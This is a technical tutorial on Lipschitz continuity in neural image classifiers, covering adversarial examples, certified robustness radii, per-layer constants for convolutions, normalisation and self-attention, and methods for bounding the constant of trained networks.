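# Why image classifiers are not usefully Lipschitz, and how smoothing gives provable robustness

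## What Lipschitz continuity is, and the guarantee it gives

Lipschitz continuity is a limit on how fast a function can change. A function is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. The smallest L that works is the function's Lipschitz constant. The function 3x has a Lipschitz constant of 3. The square root has no Lipschitz constant on the interval from 0 to 1, because its graph becomes vertical at 0. The condition is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace it to his 1864 work on Fourier series in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on neural networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant. Students usually learn about it through the theorem on when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

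Image classifiers assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. The accurate ones are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple operations, or layers, whose numerical weights are adjusted by training on labelled examples. Tiny, deliberate changes to an image can make such a network change its answer. Researchers would like to prove that no small change can do so, and they can if they know the network's Lipschitz constant and it is small. An ordinary trained network usually has a finite constant, but it is too large for the proof to yield anything. People often say that image classifiers are not Lipschitz. This is literally true of every useful classifier, because its answer jumps from one class to another, but those jumps don't prevent a proof of robustness.

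### Pixels, scores and margins

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values. Listing those values in a row and dividing each by the largest possible value turns the image into a vector x of n numbers between 0 and 1. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, n is 28 × 28 = 784. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three values per pixel, so n is 150,528. Most image files use 8 bits for each value, so the smallest possible change in a value is 1/255, or about 0.004.

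A score function F maps the image x to one score per class, F₁(x) to Fₖ(x), and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks finish with a softmax, which converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax preserves their order, so the analysis can use the scores from before it is applied. The margin M(x) is the highest score minus the second highest. If "cat" scores 9, "dog" scores 4 and every other class scores below 4, the margin is 5.

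### Small changes and adversarial examples

An altered image can be written as x + δ, where δ is the list of changes to the pixel values. Two measures of the size of δ are common. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), is its Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any single value. The two can be very different. Brightening every value of an MNIST image by one 8-bit step gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.11. Doing the same to the colour photograph gives the same ℓ∞ norm but an ℓ2 norm of 1.5. In general, the ℓ2 norm lies between the ℓ∞ norm and √n times the ℓ∞ norm.

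An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the classifier err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They treated finding one as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is the change δ with the smallest ℓ2 norm that moves the image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, but their approximate method succeeded on every network and every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

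Random testing misses these inputs because it samples typical directions rather than the worst one, which determines the Lipschitz constant. In the same paper, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel made a small MNIST network misclassify all of its training images. Random Gaussian noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on 4.3% of them.

Even a simple function's output can change a lot when its input moves a small distance in the worst direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear score, a sum of n pixel values multiplied by weights of average magnitude m. Shifting each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. This effect grows with n, while the ℓ∞ norm of the shift stays at ε. For the colour photograph, with weights of size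 0.01 and a shift of one 8-bit step, the score rises by 5.9. If that were the score for "dog" in the example above, and the score for "cat" stayed the same, the prediction would flip. The paper also uses this idea to change the class that GoogLeNet, a well-known network of the time, gave to a photograph, by changing each pixel value by about the smallest 8-bit step.

### Global and local constants

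For a score function F, the global Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant depends heavily on the norm used to measure the input change. The linear score with 150,528 weights of size 0.01 has a constant of 3.9 under the ℓ2 norm and 1,505 under the ℓ∞ norm. From here on, the norm is ℓ2 unless stated otherwise.

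A local Lipschitz constant only has to satisfy the same inequality within a neighbourhood, such as all images within a distance R of a given one. It is never larger than the global constant and may be much smaller. For example, the function x² has the constant 2 on the interval from 0 to 1, the constant 0.3 between 0.05 and 0.15, and no finite constant on the whole number line.

The Lipschitz constant can also be found from derivatives. The Jacobian of F at x is the table of its partial derivatives, with one row per score and one column per pixel value. Its norm is the largest factor by which the network stretches an infinitesimal change at that point. Along a straight line from one image to another, the total change in the scores is at most the sum of the changes over small steps, each of which is at most the local Jacobian norm times the length of the step. The Lipschitz constant over a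 region is therefore the largest Jacobian norm in it, provided that the region contains the line between any two of its points. The set of all images with values in [0,1] meets this condition, and so does a ball around one image. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the result for a single score. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which has no derivative at its corner at 0. The review handles such corners with generalised gradients, which take the limits of the derivatives at neighbouring points.

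The derivative at an image x proves nothing about the images around it, because the Jacobian norm can be tiny at x and enormous a short step away. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) set aside the gradient at the data point because it had given researchers a false sense of security before, and because a guarantee needs an upper bound over the neighbourhood.

### The certified radius

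A certified radius is a distance around an input within which the predicted class provably does not change. A margin and a Lipschitz constant are enough to compute one. Tsuzuku and colleagues published the ℓ2 version with a short proof.

Suppose F has Lipschitz constant L and the classifier assigns x to class a. Let u = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the change in the scores under a perturbation δ, and let j be any class other than a.

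1. After the perturbation, the lead of a over j is Fₐ(x) − Fⱼ(x) + uₐ − uⱼ, by the definition of u.
2. That is at least M(x) + uₐ − uⱼ, because the margin is the smallest lead that a has over any rival.
3. That is at least M(x) − (|uₐ| + |uⱼ|), since at worst the score of a falls and the score of j rises.
4. That is at least M(x) − √2 · √(uₐ² + uⱼ²). For any two numbers p and q, 2(p² + q²) − (|p| + |q|)² equals (|p| − |q|)², which is never negative.
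5. That is at least M(x) − √2 · ‖u‖₂, because uₐ and uⱼ are only two of the entries of u.
6. That is at least M(x) − √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, by the Lipschitz condition.

The last expression is positive whenever

‖δ‖₂ < M(x) / (√2 L),

and since j could be any rival, class a stays ahead of all of them. The right-hand side is the certified radius.

If the cat image has a margin of 5 and L is 10, the radius is 5 / 14.1, or 0.35. A perturbation of that length can move the score vector by at most 3.5. In the worst case, this lowers the "cat" score by 2.5 and raises the "dog" score by 2.5, which makes them equal. A radius of 0.35 allows a change of 90 grey levels to one pixel value. Spread evenly over every value, it allows about 3 grey levels each in an MNIST digit, but less than a quarter of a grey level each in the colour photograph, which has 150,528 values.

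The proof holds however δ is found, so it covers every perturbation within the radius, including sensor noise and attacks not yet invented. Brau and colleagues state a version for other norms, in which a different constant replaces √2. The constant is 2 when the ℓ∞ norm is used for both the pixels and the scores, because both scores can then move by the full amount at once.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had proved a finer result a year earlier. They work with the lead Fₐ − Fⱼ directly and bound its gradient only within a distance R of the image. Dividing the lead by that bound gives a radius for each rival, and the smallest of these is the certified radius. It is capped at R, because the gradient bound holds only within that distance, but R is free to choose. Suppose the lead over the only serious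 rival is 5, and the gradient of this lead has a norm of at most 2 within distance 1, at most 4 within distance 2 and at most 10 within distance 3. With R = 1 the quotient is 2.5, but the cap reduces the radius to 1. With R = 3 the radius is only 0.5. The best choice of the three is R = 2, which gives 1.25. For a linear classifier, where the gradient is the same everywhere, the method returns the exact distance to the nearest decision boundary.

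Their case for a local constant rests on what a good classifier should look like. Ideally its scores are nearly flat over large regions and change sharply between classes. A global constant then reflects only the sharp transitions, even for an image deep inside a flat region. In their experiments the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. The drawback is cost, since an exact local constant is out of reach for all but small networks, as Tsuzuku and colleagues point out. They set the available quantities in a chain, which reads as follows with the √2 written in:

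margin / (√2 × upper bound on L) ≤ margin / (√2 × global L) ≤ margin / (√2 × local L) ≤ size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

The local constant must hold over a neighbourhood at least as large as the radius it yields. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a certificate gives a lower bound. An estimate of L that is too low inflates the certified radius, as Brau and colleagues warn, and so invalidates the proof. The steepest slope found in a search therefore can't serve as an upper bound on L, since the search may have missed a steeper one.

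### Why only the ratio matters

Multiplying every score by 10 changes no predictions, because the largest score is still the largest. The Lipschitz constant goes from 10 to 100 and the cat's margin from 5 to 50, so the radius stays at 0.35. Dividing by 10 instead gives a constant of 1 and a margin of 0.5, and the radius is again 0.35. We therefore can't judge robustness from a Lipschitz constant without knowing the margins. If a network has a known finite constant, dividing its scores by that constant gives a network with a constant of 1 that is exactly as fragile.

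The same goes for a margin without a constant, and for softmax confidence. With only two classes, a margin of 5 gives 99.3% confidence and a margin of 0.5 gives 62%, yet in the example the two have the same certified radius. Brau and colleagues show a real case on a picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 on this picture, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Its margin is thirty times smaller, but its prediction provably holds more than three times as far out as the point where ResNet-56 fails.

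### What a certificate covers

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier labels a cat as a dog with a large margin, the formula certifies "dog" throughout the neighbourhood. Even a classifier that outputs "cat" for every picture has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and an unlimited certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that training for a very large radius pushes a network towards such constant functions.

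Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 600 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.25, its certified accuracy at 0.25 is 60%. The 100 wrong answers don't count, whatever their radii. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is ordinary accuracy, here 90%. The program that always answers "cat" has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius if a tenth of the images show cats.

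Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right and that keep their class under every perturbation of the stated size. If an attack of size 0.25 breaks 200 of the 900 correct answers, robust accuracy at that size lies between the certified 60% and 70%. Brau and colleagues stress that a classifier can be robust without being provably so, or easy to certify without being robust. Heavy training on altered images may produce a network that is hard to fool but offers no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify but may still have tiny radii.

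### Three ways of failing to be Lipschitz

With the certificate in hand, it is possible to say what the complaint about image classifiers amounts to. It has three different meanings.

Taken literally, a classifier is the map from an image to its class label. Somewhere on a straight line from an image it labels a cat to one it labels a dog, the label changes, and around that point there are pairs of images arbitrarily close together with different labels. If a change of label counts as an output change of 1, the ratio of output change to input change is 1,000 for a pair 0.001 apart and a million for a pair a millionth apart, so no finite L covers every pair. No classifier with more than one answer is therefore Lipschitz in the strict sense, even a perfect one. (Real 8-bit files sit on a grid, which limits the ratio to 255, but that bound is too large to be useful.) By convention, then, as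 Brau and colleagues explain, calling a classifier Lipschitz means that its score function is Lipschitz.

A score function can also fail to be Lipschitz if its slope has no upper limit. This happens with attention layers, the central component of transformer networks, when their inputs can be arbitrarily large. The denominator of the certificate is then infinite, so the certified radius is zero.

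Feed-forward networks made of standard layers other than attention have a finite Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown, and the upper bounds that people can compute tend to be huge. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives bounds of 2.51 × 10³ for AlexNet and 9.67 × 10¹² for GoogLeNet, although the largest ratios of output change to input change between sampled inputs were below 0.05. With the GoogLeNet bound, even a margin of 20 yields a certified radius of about 10⁻¹², which is valid but too small to be useful. Such a small radius is only weak evidence that the network is fragile, because the bound may be very loose. Szegedy and colleagues noted in 2013 that a large upper bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out.

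## Which layers keep the constant finite, and how depth multiplies it

A feed-forward network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is finite whenever every layer has a finite one. If the first layer stretches any change by at most 3 and the second by at most 2, the pair stretches it by at most 6. For two layers h and g, with h applied first, the composition rule is

Lip(g ∘ h) ≤ Lip(g) × Lip(h).

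Bounding a whole network this way takes only a constant for each layer and a multiplication.

### The parts of a convolutional network

A dense layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector. Subtracting two outputs removes b and leaves W(x − x′), so the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. As with the linear score in the previous section, small weights can add up. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with 0.01 in every entry has a spectral norm of 10. If the entries had random signs, most of their contributions would cancel, and the norm would be about 0.63.

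A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and takes a weighted sum at each position. This is also a linear operation, so its constant is again the spectral norm of a matrix. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels (parallel grids of values), each 56 by 56, that matrix has 200,704 rows and as many columns. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) showed how to compute the norm without building the matrix.

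Suppose a convolutional layer has one channel, and the image wraps around, so that a kernel sliding off the right edge picks up pixels from the left. The layer then turns a wave into a wave of the same spatial frequency, shifted and rescaled. Because it acts on each frequency separately, its norm is the largest rescaling factor. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (−1, 2, −1) turns a flat signal into zeros but multiplies the alternating signal +1, −1, +1, −1 by 4, since the weighted sum at each +1 is 1 + 2 + 1. No other frequency has a larger factor, so the Lipschitz constant is 4.

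With m channels, each frequency has an m by m matrix of factors, one for each pair of input and output channels. Sedghi and colleagues prove that the singular values of all these matrices together are exactly those of the layer. In the example above, 3,136 matrices of size 64 by 64 replace the layer's single huge matrix. By their formulas, this reduces the computation from about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations to about 9 × 10⁸, ignoring constant factors. Some earlier researchers had flattened the kernel into one matrix and used its norm, which Sedghi and colleagues say is often quite different from the layer's norm. For the kernel (−1, 2, −1), flattening gives 2.4 instead of 4, and a certificate based on 2.4 would be false.

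In practice, convolutional layers usually pad the edges with zeros instead of wrapping around. Adding a wide enough border of zeros before wrapping gives the same outputs at the original positions, so the frequency calculation on the larger grid gives an upper bound on the layer's norm. A stride of 2, which moves the kernel two pixels at a time, only discards outputs, so it can't raise the norm.

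ReLU has a constant of 1, since replacing negative numbers with 0 never moves two numbers further apart. Luo and colleagues list the constants of other activation functions: 1/4 for the sigmoid, 1 for tanh and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use. Because the constants of successive layers multiply, the bound for fifty GELUs in a row is about 450.

Max-pooling shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each window. When the window size equals the stride, the windows don't overlap and the constant is 1, as *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) notes. When windows overlap, one pixel can be the largest in several of them. With 3 by 3 windows and stride 2, some pixels belong to four windows, and raising such a pixel by 0.1 can raise four outputs by 0.1 each, which changes the output by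 0.2 in ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 constant is therefore 2, the square root of the largest number of windows that share a pixel. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) uses the number of windows, here 4, as the bound, which is valid but looser.

Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. At test time they are stored numbers, so the layer multiplies channel i by γᵢ / √(σᵢ² + ε) and adds a constant, where γᵢ is a learned scale, σᵢ² the stored variance and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest of these multipliers in absolute value. A channel with a scale of 1 and a stored standard deviation of 0.1 contributes a factor of 10. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by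 Gram Iteration* notes that calculations of a network's overall constant rarely include the batch normalisation factor. Leaving out a multiplier above 1 can make the computed constant too low to support a valid certificate. Folding the multipliers into the weights of the preceding convolution before computing its norm corrects this.

A residual connection adds a block's input x to its output φ(x), so the result is x + φ(x). The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, and x itself contributes 1, so if φ has constant L, the residual block has constant at most 1 + L. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) derives this bound and multiplies it over the blocks to bound a residual network. The bound is exact for φ(x) = 0.1x, where the residual block multiplies its input by 1.1. For φ(x) = −0.1x, the residual block multiplies its input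 by 0.9, but the bound is still 1.1 because L is 0.1 for either sign.

### Fifty layers

All of these constants are finite and most look modest, but their product over many layers can be enormous. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.1 each give an upper bound of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, for the whole network. With a constant of 2 each, the bound is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. For an image with a margin of 5, the first network has a certified radius of 0.03, which allows a single pixel value to change by nearly 8 grey levels. The second network's radius is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

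A constant of 2 per block is a reasonable assumption, because a residual block has that bound whenever φ has a constant of 1. Luo and colleagues prove a more general rule for networks that branch and rejoin: multiply the constants along each route from input to output, then add the products for all routes to get the bound. A chain of 50 residual blocks has 2⁵⁰ routes, because a signal can go through φ or around it at every block. If every φ has a constant of 1, each route contributes 1, and the sum is again about 10¹⁵.

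### Why the product overestimates

The product equals the true constant only if some input change is stretched as much as possible at every layer. Usually, consecutive layers stretch different directions the most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a norm of 2, so the product rule gives 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. If the pair is repeated 25 times, the product rule gives about 10¹⁵, while the true constant is still 1.

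ReLU is another reason the product rule overestimates the constant. Suppose a tiny network sends a number x to two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and adds their outputs to get |x|, which has a constant of 1. Both weight matrices have a norm of √2, so the product rule gives 2, because it counts both units as active even though one of them is always off.

Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, call the product bound very conservative and derive a tighter one. They compare nearby points only with one fixed image, which is all that the certificate in the previous section requires. If a unit's input is −3 at the image and cannot exceed 1 nearby, its output can rise by at most 1, and only when its input rises by 4, so ReLU contributes a factor of at most 1/4. If the input cannot exceed 0, the factor is 0, and they can drop the unit from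 the next matrix.

The method then moves through the network one layer at a time. A layer with local constant L₁ maps the ball of radius r around the image into a ball of radius rL₁ around the layer's output for that image, and the next layer's local constant only has to hold there. The product of these local constants is a valid bound and is never larger than the global product. The method helps most when r is small, because the balls can grow with depth and fewer units are provably off in a larger ball.

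### Attention has no global constant

Vision transformers cut an image into patches, for example a 14 by 14 grid of 196, and turn each patch into a vector, or token. A self-attention layer multiplies the tokens by a learned matrix, then replaces each one with a weighted average of them all. In the standard version, the weights come from dot products between tokens. Because the weights depend on the input, no fixed matrix describes the layer.

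Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz when tokens can have any size. The argument is easiest to follow when each of the N tokens is a single number.

1. The i-th output is fᵢ = Pᵢ₁x₁ + … + PᵢₙNxN, where the weight Pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(a xᵢxⱼ), the weights add up to 1, and a is a learned number other than 0.
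2. The derivative of fᵢ with respect to xᵢ is Pᵢᵢ + a xᵢPᵢᵢ(xᵢ − fᵢ) + a V. Here V is the variance of the tokens when token j counts with weight Pᵢⱼ.
3. At xᵢ = 0, every exponent is 0, so every weight is 1/N. The middle term vanishes, and the derivative is 1/N plus a times the ordinary variance of the N tokens.
4. Spreading the other tokens further apart raises the variance without limit. The Jacobian norm is at least as large as any single entry of the Jacobian, so it has no limit either.

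With a = 1 and the three tokens 0, s and −s, the derivative for the first token is 1 at s = 1, 67 at s = 10 and 6,667 at s = 100. It grows because, as s increases, a smaller move of the token is enough to shift its attention, and that shift changes the output more. At 0, the token weighs the others equally, and its output is their average, 0. When s = 10, moving it to 0.1 shifts most of the weight to the token at 10, and the output jumps to about 5.8.

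The full theorem covers tokens of any dimension, several attention operations in parallel, and every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. Kim and colleagues also show that adding bias terms to the dot products does not make the constant finite. When they searched numerically for inputs with a larger Jacobian norm, the norm kept growing throughout their plot.

### Attention on tokens of limited size

The proof works only if tokens can be arbitrarily large. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) obtained finite estimates by assuming that the tokens lie in a bounded set, and Castin, Ablin and Peyré found how the constant grows within such a set.

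 Their bound, in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), applies when there are n tokens and none is longer than R:

Lip ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n).

In this formula, V is the matrix that multiplies the tokens before the averaging, A is the matrix inside the dot products, and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. For long tokens, the bound grows roughly as R²√n. If both norms are 1, then 196 tokens of length up to 10 give a bound of about 4,850. Doubling the token length raises the bound to about 19,400. Halving the patch width instead quadruples the number of tokens and raises the bound to about 9,700.

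The bound is loose, but the true constant is also large. If V and A are identity matrices, one token at zero and 195 others split between two opposite vectors of length 10 produce a slope of at least 99, by the variance argument above. The constant also grows with n. Castin and colleagues prove that, when V is the identity, the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 up to a sequence length that practical models never reach. When they ran ordinary text through a trained language model, they saw growth closer to the fourth root of n.

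Another bound, ‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²), does not depend on n. The estimates in *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* likewise cover sequences of different lengths. With ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1, this bound is about 30 for tokens of norm up to 1, which is below the 54 that the first formula gives for 196 tokens. For tokens of norm up to 10, it is about 10⁸⁹.

Very steep points are exceptional. Castin and colleagues show that when almost any arrangement of tokens is scaled up, each token ends up attending to a single other token, and the slope eventually stays at or below about ‖V‖√n. This helps certify an image only if one can rule out exceptions near it.

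### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation limits the size of the tokens that reach a transformer's attention layers. For each token, it subtracts the mean of the token's entries, divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is their variance, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. With scales of 1 and shifts of 0, a normalised token of D entries has length at most √D. R then depends only on the network's parameters and not on the image, so attention after normalisation has a finite Lipschitz constant, though this constant need not be small. At a common width of 768 entries, R is 27.7, and the first bound for 196 tokens rises from 4,850 to about 37,000.

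Layer normalisation can also have a steep slope, because it divides by the token's own standard deviation, which can be close to zero. Batch normalisation at test time divides by a stored number instead. For a token with two entries, t and −t, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is |t|. Without ε, the first output would be t/|t|, which jumps from −1 to 1 as t passes through 0. With ε, it is t/√(t² + ε), which is smooth and has a slope of 1/√ε at 0. If ε is 10⁻⁶, that slope is 1,000.

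The same holds for longer tokens. Under the ℓ2 norm, the slope at a token with variance σ² is at most the largest scale divided by √(σ² + ε), so only ε keeps the slope bounded as the variance approaches zero. Kim and colleagues derive a bound for the ℓ∞ norm that also grows as 1/√ε, with an extra factor of roughly D. They describe this bound as loose.

### A finite constant on real images

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the first tokens have limited length. Attention takes weighted averages, which are never longer than the longest vector being averaged. Dense layers multiply lengths by finite factors and add fixed vectors, so the tokens stay bounded at every later layer. On a bounded range, each attention layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, and so does each normalisation layer with a positive ε. By the composition rule, the whole transformer has a finite constant on the set of all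 images. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, do not consider the restriction to bounded inputs a significant limitation in practice, though their model leaves out layer normalisation.

A vision transformer is therefore Lipschitz on real images but, as Kim and colleagues stress, this does not establish how large the constant is. With the figures above, normalisation followed by attention has a bound of 1,000 × 37,000, or 3.7 × 10⁷. Twelve such blocks have a bound of about 10⁹¹, even without their dense layers. The certified radius for a margin of 5 is then below 10⁻⁹⁰.

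That number is a large overestimate, but the two operations can both be steep at the same input. When the shifts are 0, layer normalisation is steepest at a token with zero variance, which it maps to the zero vector. Attention is steep when one token is zero and the others are spread out. If V and A are identity matrices and the 195 other tokens have length 27.7 and are split between opposite directions, the slope through the two operations exceeds 700,000. Whether any photograph brings a trained network near such a point is an empirical question, but a global bound has to allow for it unless someone proves that none does.

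## How large the constant is in trained networks

Researchers can't compute the Lipschitz constant of a trained network exactly, so they bound it from above and below. They use the weights to calculate an upper bound that holds for every input. The lower bound is the steepest slope found, usually the largest Jacobian norm over a set of images. For a large image classifier, the upper bound can be about 10⁴⁰ times the lower one.

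### Why exact computation is out of reach

A ReLU network is linear over any region of inputs where the same units are active. With one hidden layer, its Jacobian is M₂DM₁, where M₁ and M₂ are the weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this product over all the activation patterns that some input produces. A layer of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

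Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding this maximum is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to stay fast as the network grows. Their proof encodes a known hard problem as a network whose single output is the sum of its hidden units. The slope of this network is the sum of the weight vectors of the active units. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every subset of units is active for some input, so the constant is the length of the longest sum that any subset of the vectors can make. Finding that subset is a quadratic optimisation problem already known to be NP-hard.

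The theorem is about the worst case, and the constant is easy to estimate for some small networks. When the input has only two dimensions, a search over a fine grid finds the constant almost exactly.

### Upper bounds from the weights

The upper bound that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' spectral norms. Scaman and Virmaux extended it to any network built from differentiable operations with an algorithm called AutoLip, which goes through the operations in order and bounds how much each can stretch a change in the original input. For a plain chain of layers, AutoLip gives this product. To find the norm of a large convolution, it repeatedly applies the layer and then its transpose to a vector, rescaling the result each time, so that the vector gradually turns towards the direction the layer stretches most. This is fast enough for networks the size of AlexNet and ResNet50.

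Their second algorithm, SeqLip, gives a tighter estimate than the product of the norms. It handles one activation layer at a time, searches for the unit slopes between 0 and 1 that let the neighbouring weight matrices stretch a change the most, and multiplies the results. The network in the previous section computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so its slope is σ₁ − σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the slopes of the two units. The largest absolute value of this difference is 1, so SeqLip gives the true constant, while the product of the norms is 2.

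Exhaustive search is practical up to about 20 units per layer, which means about a million patterns. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search that can miss the maximum, so its result may be lower than the true constant and cannot support a certificate. In cases small enough to check, the greedy result was within 1% of the exact SeqLip value.

Their measurements on small networks show how the upper bounds drift away as depth grows:

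| Network | AutoLip | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 dense layers, 2 inputs | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 10 dense layers, 2 inputs | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| 4 convolutional layers, MNIST | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 10 convolutional layers, MNIST | 4.5 × 10⁶ | 8.2 × 10⁵ | 108 |

The slopes for the dense networks come from a grid search, so they are close to the true constants. AutoLip therefore overestimates the constant by a factor of 5 with four layers and about 1,100 with ten. SeqLip reduces the ten-layer estimate by a factor of 8. In an idealised case, where each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random, SeqLip would reduce the estimate by a factor of π per activation layer, or nearly 30,000 over nine layers. For the convolutional networks, the SeqLip figures come from the greedy search, and the slopes come from a randomised search that Scaman and Virmaux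 suspect missed steeper slopes.

A tighter method, LipSDP, comes from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. Suppose the input of unit i then changes by pᵢ and its output by qᵢ. ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so qᵢ lies between 0 and pᵢ, and qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) is never negative. LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ, with weights λᵢ ≥ 0, for which

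‖Δf‖² + Σ λᵢqᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for all values of Δx and the qᵢ, where Δf is the change in the output. Dropping the sum, which is never negative, leaves ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², so √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

In the |x| network, a change of d in the input changes the two units' inputs by d and −d. With both weights equal to 2, the left-hand side is

(q₁ + q₂)² + 2q₁(d − q₁) + 2q₂(−d − q₂) = d² − (d − q₁ + q₂)².

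This is at most d², so ρ = 1 works and the bound is again exact. For larger networks, a solver finds the best weights by semidefinite programming, which is optimisation under the constraint that a matrix has no positive (or no negative) eigenvalues. Such a problem has no false optima where the solver could get stuck.

The computation required limits LipSDP to fairly small networks. Fazlyab and colleagues used a nine-core computer with 16 GB of memory. With one weight per unit, a single hidden layer of 1,000 units took 28 seconds and one of 3,000 took 12 minutes. Using one weight per layer cut the time for 3,000 units to 8 minutes but gave a looser bound. On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, the version with one weight per unit gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. Their largest network had 50,000 units in 500 layers. They divided it into five-layer pieces and multiplied the bounds, which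 brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. By comparison, the first convolution of ResNet50, a standard 50-layer classifier, has 802,816 outputs.

### Lower bounds from images

The Jacobian norm at any one image is a lower bound on the constant, and the largest norm over many images is a tighter one. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, used this method on networks trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes. Each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Computing one for every photograph, for a single set of weights, takes almost as much computation as training ResNet50 from scratch, so they sampled 200,000 photographs for ResNet50 and 50,000 for a vision transformer.

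Sampling the training set makes the estimate of the largest norm only slightly less accurate. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, the largest norm over the whole training set was about 279. Over random subsets of 200,000 photographs, it averaged 249, about 11% less.

Comparing pairs of images gives a weaker lower bound. In one small network, the largest ratio of output change to input change between training examples was 8.8, while the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4. Each ratio reflects only the average slope along the line between two images, so a short steep stretch may barely raise it.

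Khromov and Singh argue that the largest Jacobian norm on the training data is close to the true maximum over realistic inputs. In a two-dimensional problem with 45 training points, the largest norm was 135.8 on the training data and 144.2 in a dense search of the whole area, while the product of the layer norms was 389.1. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, which ran close to training points. For ResNet18, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 photographs with the largest norms. The norms at these blends were higher than on ordinary photographs, but by less than a factor of 2. Adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 pictures also made little difference, raising the largest norm from 634 to 658 in one network and lowering it from 148 to 140 in another.

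These checks make it plausible that the steepest ordinary images are about as steep as the data gets. They don't rule out much steeper places elsewhere, because the blends weren't chosen to find the steepest point, and attacks are designed to find a wrong answer, where the slope may be modest. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer dense network, the lower bound was 10.0 from the data and 17.1 from a grid search, and in their ten-layer MNIST network it was 38 from the data and 108 from a randomised search. A lower bound therefore can't replace L in the certificate.

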